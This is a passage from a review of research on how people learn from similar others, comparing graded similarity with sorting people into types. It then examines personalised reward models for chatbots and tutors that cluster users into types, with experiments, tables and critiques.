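Experiment 2 included solo rounds, in which participants couldn't see their teammates' grids. Participants scored higher in group rounds, so seeing the grids helped. But much of what looked like copying also happened in solo rounds. In group rounds, participants' next click was 5.44 tiles closer to a teammate's tile if that tile had given the maximum reward than if it had given none. In solo rounds the difference was 4.29 tiles, because participants independently found the same high-reward areas. Only about a fifth of the effect came from seeing what teammates did.

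Most distinctively, the model predicts that people will explore next to a teammate's good tile as well as clicking the tile itself. In Experiment 1, clicks on adjacent tiles increased with the teammate's reward twice as fast as exact copies did. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because a tile has up to four adjacent tiles and only one tile counts as an exact copy. Experiment 2 provides better evidence, since adjacent clicks increased more steeply with the teammate's reward in group rounds than in solo rounds.

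The models' prediction errors are close. In Experiment 1, the average error per participant, over about 110 choices, was 356.9 for the social noise model and 357.2 for decision biasing, which doesn't include similarity. In the group rounds of Experiment 2, the errors were 365.5 for social noise, 367.2 for decision biasing and 369.4 for the asocial model. The probability of 0.98 in the table doesn't contradict this, because a model can be the best fit for more participants than any rival but still for fewer than half of them, as the social noise model was.

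These results show that some people can learn from others who differ from them without dividing them into types. They don't show what people do when types exist, because all three teammates were equally similar to the participant and nobody had to choose whom to copy. Witt and colleagues leave open whether people whose teammates varied in similarity would learn only from the most similar one, or from all of them while assigning more noise to the less similar ones. The second possibility would only require a separate value of s for each teammate. However, extra noise can only make a teammate's result less useful, so it can't make a good result for someone with opposite tastes count as evidence against an option.

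### When correlation is enough to trust a stranger

Estimating a separate noise level for each person still requires a record with that person, and you have none with Dan. You only know that your tastes correlate with Ann's and that hers correlate with his.

Call your correlation with Ann r₁ and Ann's with Dan r₂. Your correlation with Dan must be at least

r₁r₂ − √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²))

If each person's tastes are represented by an arrow, the correlation between two people is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. Your angle with Dan can't be larger than your angle with Ann plus her angle with him. If your correlation with Ann (r₁) and hers with Dan (r₂) are both 0.8, each angle is about 37°, so you and Dan are at most 74° apart and your correlation with him is at least 0.28. If both are 0.7, each angle is about 46°, the sum is just over 90°, and the minimum correlation between you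 and Dan is −0.02. This minimum is positive only if r₁² + r₂² is greater than 1.

*Correlation is Not (Always) Transitive* gives a simulated example in which two correlations are 0.68 and 0.70 and the third is −0.05, about as low as the bound allows. Safer and Watson (2008), in *Using Correlation in Studies of Studies*, work out which pairs of correlations guarantee that the third is at least a given size. For example, you would need two correlations of about 0.87 to guarantee one of at least 0.5 with Dan.

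The limit is stricter for choices between two options. If people pick each option about equally often, a correlation of 0.7 means that they agree on 85% of choices. You and Ann then disagree on 15%, as do Ann and Dan, so you and Dan can disagree on at most 30%, which means your correlation with him is at least 0.40.

| Both correlations with Ann | Lowest possible with Dan | Lowest possible, two-option choices | Expected if the differences are unrelated |
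|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| 0.7 | −0.02 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| 0.6 | −0.28 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | −0.50 | 0.00 | 0.25 |

These limits apply to true correlations, which a learner rarely knows. If you and Ann have rated ten dishes and your ratings correlate at 0.8, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.34 to 0.95. So the guarantee will seldom help someone who has just arrived in town.

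If you agree with Ann, and Ann agrees with Dan, you and Dan won't necessarily agree. To infer that you do, the learner needs a further assumption, such as that people fall into groups. If you and Ann agree because you belong to the same group, and Ann and Dan agree for the same reason, then you and Dan also share that group and should be about as alike as either pair.

The last column of the table instead uses the assumption that the ways you differ from Ann are unrelated to the ways Dan differs from her. Your expected correlation with Dan is then r₁r₂. *When is correlation transitive?* argues more generally that positive correlations tend to carry over on average, even when this isn't guaranteed. A learner who relies on this tendency will trust Dan somewhat without needing groups.

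The same rule reproduces the preference for B over A in the experiments that equated pairwise overlap. When C agreed with the participant on seven of eight issues, C's answers imply a correlation of 0.19 with B and −0.19 with A. The signs reverse when C agreed on only one issue.

### A few dimensions of taste

Correlations summarise how similar people are without explaining why. A learner could go further and assume that tastes vary along a few dimensions, such as how much someone likes heat or sweetness. The value of a dish to a person is then

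U = w₁ × heat + w₂ × sweetness

where w₁ and w₂ are that person's weights. Each person is a point on a map, and people can be anywhere on it, with no clusters.

Suppose you care only about heat, Dan cares only about sweetness, and Ann cares equally about both. If heat and sweetness vary independently across dishes, Ann's preferences have a correlation of 0.71 with yours and with Dan's, but yours and Dan's are uncorrelated. A learner who multiplied the correlations would expect 0.5 between you and Dan, while a learner with the map would see that Ann agrees with each of you for a different reason. With only one dimension this couldn't happen, because anyone who shared Ann's liking for heat would share yours.

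With the map, you may also not need Ann's choices. If Dan keeps ordering the hottest dish available, you can infer from his own orders how much he values heat and compare that with how much you value it. Ann's choices matter when the relevant features are hidden, as with the coloured gems in the transfer experiment. You then have to work out the dimensions from which people agree on which items, and Ann's choices connect the items you know to the items Dan chose from.

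Describing people by dimensions saves effort, just as Taylor-Davies and colleagues argue that sorting them into types does. Storing separate values of 100 dishes for each of 20 people takes 2,000 numbers. Four types take 400 values and 20 labels, while two dimensions take 200 numbers for the dishes and 40 for the people. Which takes less storage depends on how many types or dimensions real tastes require, so saving effort isn't in itself a reason to prefer types.

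A learner might not even need a description of people's tastes. Schultner, Molleman and Lindström (2025), in *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies*, propose that people learn from reward which features of others, such as their success or what they do, to rely on when learning from them. In six experiments with 1,941 people, participants adjusted their social learning to the rewards they had received. Someone who had done well by following red agents could go on following them for that reason alone.

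### A model of social values with one population and no groups

Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, directly compared types with dimensions for social values, the weight people give to their own payoff and to somebody else's. Participants watched a player choose between two ways of allocating points to the player and another person, then predicted that player's later choices.

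In the researchers' model, the observer starts with a bell-shaped distribution over each weight, which represents the population. After each choice, the observer uses Bayes' rule and the softmax rule to update the distribution for that player. The model therefore assumes a single population with an average and a spread, but no groups. What the observer learns about one player doesn't change what they expect of the next.

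In the first experiment, 83 people each made 160 predictions about four computer players. One player valued its own payoff and the other person's equally, one cared only about its own, one wanted to gain while the other person lost, and one tried to reduce its own payoff. This setting seems to favour an explanation based on types, since each player really was a different type.

The researchers tested type models by limiting the observer to three or four points on a map of the two weights. They tried all 14,950 such combinations, plus a sample with five or six types. The continuous model scored 5,811 (lower is better), and the best type model scored about 8,470. A model that started with the four true types and their true frequencies scored 17,381, the worst in the main comparison.

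The type models score surprisingly badly. The paper gives 13,272 as the score for chance, but a model that gave each answer a probability of 50% would score about 9,205 on 13,280 answers. The published figure is almost exactly 1 per answer, the average for a model that draws a random probability between 0 and 1 each time. The best type model scores only slightly better than 9,205. The continuous model does much better, giving participants' answers a typical probability of about 65%.

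However, these types were unusually rigid, because everyone of a given type had exactly the same weights. Nobody tested a version in which weights varied within a type. The continuous model also had a noise setting fitted to each participant, while the paper mentions adjusting only the prior probabilities in the type models. Part of the gap could therefore come from the continuous model's extra flexibility.

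Participants also saw plenty of choices from each player, and types help most when people have seen only a few. Stanley and colleagues acknowledge that simpler types might work better with less information. Their result is good evidence that people can track a familiar person's values by degrees, but we can't infer from it how people judge a stranger.

In the second experiment, 73 students played with each other, and the researchers estimated the students' own values from their choices. On average, the students gave their own payoff a weight of 0.68 and the other person's a weight of 0.05, and a third gave the other person's a negative weight. In simulations, the method recovered both weights fairly well, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.86 between true and estimated values. But averages and spreads can't show whether the students fell into clusters.

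The researchers checked whether everyone needed the same utility function. A second equation fitted 37 of the 73 people better than the equation that fitted best overall. People fitted by the same equation form a subgroup of a kind, but they share a way of evaluating payoffs and may want quite different things. Using both equations captured 98.1% of the explainable improvement over chance, compared with 95.4% for the single equation, so the single equation was already a good description.

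### Data that would tell types from gradients

An experimenter could vary how often a demonstrator has agreed with the participant and test whether trust changes suddenly or gradually. This needs a long record, because the two accounts make very similar predictions after six items. The table shows the probability a learner should assign, after forty items, to a demonstrator agreeing with them on the next one.

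| Agreements out of forty | Dyadic similarity | Clustering model (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 24 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 26 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| 28 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| 32 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| 40 | 0.98 | 0.75 |

Most of the change in the clustering learner comes between 24 and 28 agreements, when it becomes sure that the two people share a group. After that, more agreement makes almost no difference. A learner that expected more uniform groups would level off above 0.75. But any clustering learner should be nearly indifferent between two people who are both clearly in its group, even if one has agreed with it 32 times and the other 40. A graded learner should clearly prefer the one who has agreed 40 times. None of the experiments described here offered participants that choice.

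The experimenter would have to analyse each participant separately, because if people switch suddenly but at different points, their average will still rise smoothly. Asking participants how confident they are would also help, because a graded learner who always copies the more similar of two people will also switch suddenly.

People who lie between two clusters provide another test. Suppose members of one type pick yellow items 90% of the time and members of the other pick them 10% of the time. A new person has picked yellow five times out of ten. A learner who assumes there are only these two types and a graded learner with a uniform prior both give the next yellow pick a probability of 0.5. But the first thinks the person belongs to one of the types and can't tell which, while the second thinks the person likes both colours.

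If the person then picks yellow once more, the first learner's probability rises to 0.82 and the second's only to 0.54. A learner who can add new types falls in between, at 0.61, if each existing type already has ten people and α = 1. This learner would have given a 75% probability to the newcomer belonging to a new type. The more readily a learner adds types, the harder it is to distinguish from a graded one, so this test can rule out a few fixed types more easily than it can rule out types altogether.

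Chains of acquaintances would distinguish the accounts more clearly. Suppose you agree with Ann on 75% of a long list of choices, and Ann agrees with Dan on 75% of another. If you are all in one group, you should expect to agree 75% of the time with Dan, and also with a friend of his who agrees with him that often. A learner who multiplies correlations would expect 62.5% agreement with Dan and 56% with the friend. The transfer experiment couldn't detect this difference because its agents agreed perfectly, so the multiplied correlations would stay at 1. Repeating it with agents who agree only most of the time would show whether people trust agents less the further along the chain they are.

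## Reward models that sort users into types

A chatbot's developers may know which of two answers thousands of earlier users preferred, but a new user will make only a few such choices before expecting answers that suit them. Developers usually use these records to train a reward model, which scores answers by how much people would like them. A standard reward model pools everyone's choices and learns one utility function. Some recent systems instead assume that users fall into types and learn a utility function for each type.

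### From a few choices to a type

In a mixture model, each type k makes up a share ρₖ of the population and has its own utility function. When a user chooses between two answers, the softmax rule turns the difference in utility into a probability for each answer. (With only two options, engineers call this the Bradley–Terry model.) Multiplying the probabilities of all the user's choices under type k gives the likelihood Lₖ, and Bayes' rule gives the probability that the user belongs to that type:

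p(type k | choices) = ρₖLₖ / Σⱼ ρⱼLⱼ

The prediction for the next choice is again the types' average, weighted by these probabilities.

Suppose there are two equally common types of user. One picks the shorter of two answers 80% of the time, and the other 30%. Each choice of the shorter answer multiplies the odds that a user is the first type by 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7. The table is for a new user who keeps picking the shorter answer. The pooled model has one probability for everyone, and the individual model starts with a uniform prior and uses only this user's choices.

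| Short picks so far | Probability of the first type | Next pick is short: mixture | Pooled | Individual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.80 |

The individual model makes almost the same predictions as the mixture here, because it is predicting a fourth choice about length from three earlier ones. Types help more with a new kind of choice. Suppose the first type also prefers answers with a worked example 70% of the time, and the second 20%. After the user has picked the short answer three times, the mixture gives a probability of 0.67 that they will prefer a worked example, although they have never faced that choice. The individual model still gives 0.50, and the pooled model 0.45.

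The developer first has to find the types. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, find them among robot users who label short clips of movement as good or bad. Their method starts with a fixed number of rough utility functions. It then alternates between assigning each user to the most probable type, using the equation above, and refitting each type's utility function to its members' labels. The function for a type with few members could fit their labels too closely, so the method also lets all other users' labels slightly influence each fit.

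Kim and colleagues use types partly because makers of powered exoskeletons for medical use in the United States have to validate the software and evaluate it clinically. A manufacturer could do this for a handful of ways of walking, but not for one per customer. Kim and colleagues report that, in simulated locomotion tasks with few and noisy labels, a policy for each type did better than a single shared policy or a separate policy for each user.

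### Block models and inverse reinforcement learning

Mixtures of this kind were in use before chatbots. Guimerà, Llorente and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting Human Preferences Using the Block Structure of Complex Social Networks*, predicted film ratings with a block model, which sociologists had developed to describe social networks. The model sorts users and films into groups at the same time, and the probability of each rating depends only on the user's group and the film's group. The researchers averaged the predictions over a large sample of groupings instead of picking the best one, and gave more weight to groupings that explained the ratings better.

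The researchers tested the model on five splits of 100,000 ratings of 1,682 films by 943 people, hiding a fifth of the ratings in each split. The model predicted the hidden ratings more accurately than three implementations of leading algorithms on all five. But sampling the groupings was slow, and the researchers thought that even ten times as much data might be hard to handle.

Inverse reinforcement learning uses actions instead of ratings and searches for the utility function that would make a sequence of actions most likely. *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hausladen, Engel and Schubert, 2026) describes its use by engineers for robots and self-driving cars, and by biologists for animals. A single utility function fits badly if the behaviour comes from several, so some versions infer more than one. Researchers then have to choose how many, usually by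 adding functions until the improvement in fit no longer justifies the extra parameters.

### A tutor that learns from earlier students

In *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026) describe CODuel, a system that starts with no data about anyone. They tested it as a mathematics tutor with six teaching styles, such as rigorous proofs, worked examples and guiding questions. Students arrive one at a time, ask 24 questions each, and do not return. For each question, CODuel shows answers in two styles and the student picks one.

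CODuel represents a student's preferences with seven weights. Six describe how much the student likes each style, and the seventh describes how closely the student's choices follow an automatic rating of which styles suit the question. After each session, CODuel uses all the completed sessions to refit a mixture of bell-shaped distributions over these weights. Each distribution in the mixture resembles a type, but students in the same one can have different weights.

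This mixture is the prior for each new student. Each choice the student makes changes the probability of every component, as in the example about short answers, and the estimate of the student's weights within each component. CODuel sometimes shows a slightly worse pair of answers if the student's choice between them would help distinguish the components.

The researchers scored each system by how close the displayed answers came to the student's two favourites. Showing random pairs would score 0, and always showing the two favourites would score 100. In one set of students, 350 new students shared eight new profiles. In the other two sets, each of the 350 students had a different combination of traits, and students in the last set also had personal quirks, such as disliking numbered lists.

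| System | Use of other students' choices | Eight profiles | Mixed traits | Traits and quirks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RUCB | Pools everyone | 17 | 32 | 34 |
| CoLSTIM | None | 33 | 28 | 28 |
| COLDB | Sorts students into clusters | 22 | 38 | 38 |
| CODuel, one student at a time | None | 30 | 27 | 28 |
| CODuel | Learns a mixture | 48 | 44 | 46 |

The last two rows make the cleanest comparison, because they show CODuel with and without what it learns from other students. The full system uses earlier sessions both to build the mixture and to adjust the automatic ratings. Removing only the mixture increased avoidable losses by 29% to 31%, while removing only the adjustment increased them by 2% to 4%. Learning from other students helped more as the number of earlier students grew. The full system's avoidable losses were 14% to 16% lower than those of the version that learns about each student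 separately among the first quarter of students, and 27% to 31% lower among the last quarter.

Sorting students into clusters didn't reliably help. COLDB did worse than CoLSTIM on the eight profiles, even though those students did come in types. Students with different profiles had less in common than students in the other two sets, so pooling a student with the wrong cluster probably did more harm. COLDB's designers also intended it for users who return, and 24 choices may not be enough to place someone accurately.

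CODuel didn't need types either. When Puech and colleagues replaced the mixture with a single bell-shaped distribution that could learn how preferences vary together, the system's performance differed by only 0.3%. They ran this comparison on the development students, who also came from eight profiles. Allowing students to differ from the average did matter. A single narrow type increased avoidable losses by 16% in development and by 9% to 30% in the final tests. These results fit the previous section's accounts of graded similarity.

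In simulations with simpler artificial users, CODuel had its largest advantage over other systems when users fell into a few discrete types, and its smallest when they varied smoothly. The students were artificial too, played by a language model that also made the choices used to measure success. Two of the researchers judged 204 comparisons on the students' behalf and agreed with the language model 73% and 74% of the time, slightly more than they agreed with each other. This suggests that the language model followed the students' profiles reasonably well, but it doesn't show that real students have preferences like these.

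### Tests on real users' choices

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *P-GenRM*, tested a different system on people's choices between chatbot answers. Their system is a language model that reads a user's past choices, describes what the user seems to want, turns that description into weighted criteria and scores new answers against them.

The system also sorts these descriptions into 50 clusters, called prototypes. It assigns a new user to the nearest prototype, finds the users in that cluster who are most similar to the new user, and scores the answers again as if each of them were asking. It then averages these scores with the new user's own. The table gives the percentage of choices each method predicted correctly in two datasets. All the methods used versions of the same eight-billion-parameter language model.

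| Method | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward model | 67.2 | 63.3 |
| PAL, which describes users as blends of prototypes | 57.3 | 56.7 |
| P-GenRM, one scoring from the user's own history | 72.7 | 65.3 |
| Sixteen scorings from the user's own history | 73.9 | 66.7 |
| Eight from the user's history, eight from similar users | 74.9 | 67.4 |
| Eight from similar users only | 66.9 | 57.7 |

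The fourth and fifth rows show what the prototypes add, because both average sixteen scorings. Replacing half the user's own scorings with those of similar users raised accuracy by about one percentage point in each dataset, which is no more than the standard errors. Without the user's own history, accuracy was no better than the pooled model's in Chatbot Arena and much worse in PRISM. Members of the same prototype were therefore poor substitutes for each other. The system forms prototypes from written descriptions of what users want, so it might partly be grouping people who ask about similar topics.

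PAL, an earlier system that also uses prototypes, did much worse than the pooled model. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to PAL, because Zhang and colleagues ran it themselves and trained the pooled model on a larger, unfiltered version of the data. But the filtered data favour personalisation in general, since the benchmark's creators had selected users whose choices seemed highly personal.

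*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) reports a less encouraging result from data without that filter. It splits each user's utility function into a part that everyone shares and a part specific to that user. The model has no types, but if users' preferences formed types that differed along the model's dimensions, the user-specific parts should have captured some of the difference.

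They fitted the model to 1,029 people in PRISM and 200 in another dataset, Community Alignment, where the median user had made 225 choices. The shared part predicted choices in Community Alignment about three percentage points more accurately than the original reward model. Adding the individual parts changed accuracy by −0.07 points, with a standard deviation of 0.19. Restricting the analysis to users with at least 200 choices made no difference.

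The researchers then held back 60 users and gave the model 5, 10, 25 or 50 choices from each. Adapting to these users never beat treating them like everybody else. With five choices, it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, because the model was fitting noise.

A method that can't detect individual preferences would produce the same result, so Eldagla and colleagues tested theirs by adding artificial, opposite preferences for two groups of users to the PRISM data. Accuracy rose from 54% to about 83%. The method can therefore find strong differences of this kind, but it could have missed weaker ones, or ones that its fixed description of the answers doesn't capture. P-GenRM rereads the text of past choices for each question, which may let it use information that Eldagla and colleagues' model lacks.

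Eldagla and colleagues also found a flaw that casts doubt on the earlier success of LoRe, a system that gives each user personal weights. Its released code formatted the preferred answers as ordinary text and the rejected ones as lists with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could identify the preferred answer from the punctuation alone. With the formatting corrected, accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the original reward model.

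*Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026) tried the simplest use of types in a smaller experiment, sorting 21 workers into two groups and training a reward model for each. It reports accuracies of 53.2% and 52.7% for the two groups, compared with 52.1% for a pooled model. All three are close to the 50% expected from guessing, so the experiment gives little evidence about whether the groups were real.

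### People who switch between intentions

These models assume a user's utility function stays the same. *MiCRo* (2025) relaxes this slightly by letting the probability of each type depend on the question, so the same person can resemble one type when asking for medical advice and another when asking for a joke. Hausladen and colleagues go further by letting people switch between utility functions during a single game.

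The study covered 50,390 decisions by 2,938 people in public goods games. In each round, every player receives some money and decides how much to put into a shared fund. The experimenter multiplies the fund and divides it equally among the players. With four players and a return of 0.4 to each, for example, contributing one coin costs the contributor a net 0.6 coins but gives the group 1.6. The group earns the most if everyone contributes all their money, but each player earns more by contributing nothing.

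The researchers first clustered players by how their own and their group's contributions changed over time. Their method could match two players who stopped cooperating in different rounds, because it compared the shapes of their histories and not just the amounts in each round. In ten-round games, they chose six clusters, including steady cooperators, people who never contributed much, and people who cooperated at first and then abruptly stopped.

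They then used inverse reinforcement learning to infer the intentions behind the contributions, where an intention is a utility function that a player may adopt in one round and drop in the next. The model estimates the probability of each intention in every round and how often players switch. The researchers chose two intentions, one cooperative and one selfish, because adding the second improved predictions more than any later addition. However, it raised the Bayesian information criterion, a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters. If lower values are better, as is usual, this criterion favoured a single intention.

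One cluster kept alternating between the two. Hausladen and colleagues call these players Switchers and count 628 of them across all the games, or 21.4% of players. Earlier studies often put such players in a residual category with labels like "confused". The researchers argue that switching is a distinct way of playing, and that others should be patient with a Switcher who stops contributing, because Switchers often start again.

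Switching is hard to distinguish from noise, though. Switchers changed intention with a probability of 39% to 48% per round, and someone who chose at random would look much the same. The share of Switchers also fell from 41% in seven-round games to none in thirty-round games, which could mean that people settle on a strategy with experience. Following the same players through a long game would test this more directly than comparing different players in games of different lengths.

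The clusters are loose. They account for 29.5% of the variation in players' histories, and 26.9% of players were closer to another cluster than to their own. Knowing a new player's cluster would therefore leave most of their behaviour unexplained.

### When a type is only a useful summary

A mixture can predict choices well even if the population contains no types. In the example about short answers, the average probability of a short pick was 0.55, with a standard deviation of 0.25. Suppose instead that people's probabilities vary smoothly, following a Beta distribution with the same average and standard deviation. After three short picks, this Beta model gives the next one a probability of 0.78, close to the mixture's 0.77. The predictions differ clearly only with more evidence, such as ten short picks in a row, after which the mixture gives 0.80 and the Beta model gives 0.90.

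*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) surveys 70 works, most of them about how language models should represent human disagreement. It makes the general objection that a component that predicts people's choices need not correspond to a stable value, a community or a social group. This matters little if a developer only wants to guess which answer a user will like, but much more if the developer claims that the system represents several communities' views, or lets each component influence a decision on behalf of the people it supposedly stands for.

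They suggest checking whether the same components reappear when researchers resample the data, and whether they predict answers to new questions. The components should also predict better than simple descriptions of users or a few of the users' earlier answers. Earlier answers can be hard to beat. When Zhang and colleagues asked an untrained language model to predict choices in PRISM, telling it the user's demographics raised accuracy from 52.0% to 53.0%, while showing it some of the user's past choices raised accuracy to 56.2%. A type that only stands in for age or nationality would add little to a system that already has a few answers.

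Components sometimes correspond partly to social groups. Guimerà and colleagues gave their block model no information about gender, yet 83% of the pairs of users who almost certainly shared a group were of the same gender, compared with 58% of the pairs who almost certainly didn't. Gender was related to taste in films, but that doesn't mean the groups were communities of men and women.

Names for components need checking too. Wu and Bodhwani recommend validating them with people, since a numerical difference doesn't show what a component means. Eldagla and colleagues found that even an automatic label can depend on the language model used to produce it. They had two language models write examples of the same six concepts, then measured the direction that separated high from low examples of each concept for each model. The two models' directions broadly agreed for five concepts but were somewhat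 opposed for repetition. A researcher could therefore conclude that a group likes repetition or dislikes it, depending on which model wrote the examples.

The number of components can also change whose preferences count. Suppose a developer gives the two types in the example equal weight, so the average probability of a short pick is 0.55. If the software splits the first type into two nearly identical ones, equal weighting raises the average to 0.63, although nobody's preferences have changed. Weighting each type by its share of users avoids this, but Wu and Bodhwani point out that it estimates public opinion only if the types divide the population properly. If the components leave out a view, changing the weights can't restore it.

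### Users who fit no type

A simple mixture has to treat every user as some combination of its types. Suppose a new user picks the shorter answer 60% of the time. After 50 choices, 30 of them short, the mixture assigns a 99% probability to the user belonging to the first type and predicts a short pick with probability 0.79. The pooled model's prediction of 0.55 is closer to the user's actual rate. The start of the report described how assigning someone to the wrong type makes predictions worse. Here no type is right, and more evidence only raises the probability that the mixture assigns to a wrong one.

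A developer can reduce the problem by adding a broad component for people unlike anyone seen before. Suppose this component has a prior probability of 5% and treats every rate of short picks as equally likely. After three short picks, it hardly changes the prediction. After the 50 choices, its probability rises to 77%, and the prediction is 0.64.

CODuel includes such a component. After n students, the component's prior probability is at least α/(α + n), the same as the probability that a new customer sits at an empty table in the Chinese restaurant process. Puech and colleagues set α to 20, so this minimum is about 71% after eight students and 5% after 350. Kim and colleagues' method has no such component and assigns every user to one of a fixed number of types, however badly that type fits. P-GenRM also uses the nearest prototype, but it keeps the user's own history as well.

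Zhang and colleagues checked whether P-GenRM neglected small groups in PRISM. Its prototypes contained between 18 and 930 examples each, and accuracy averaged 65.2% across prototypes and 65.3% across all examples, so small prototypes did about as well as large ones. But someone who fits no prototype is still assigned to the nearest one, so these averages could hide poor predictions for such people. Comparing accuracy with each user's distance from the nearest prototype would show whether predictions are worse for them.

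As a further safeguard, CODuel uses what it has learned about the population only while this predicts earlier students' choices better than treating each student separately. In a simulated population with nothing useful to learn, CODuel without this check had avoidable losses 13% higher than learning about each student separately, while the full system did no worse. But the check averages over all earlier students, so it can't protect an unusual student in a population where types work well for most.
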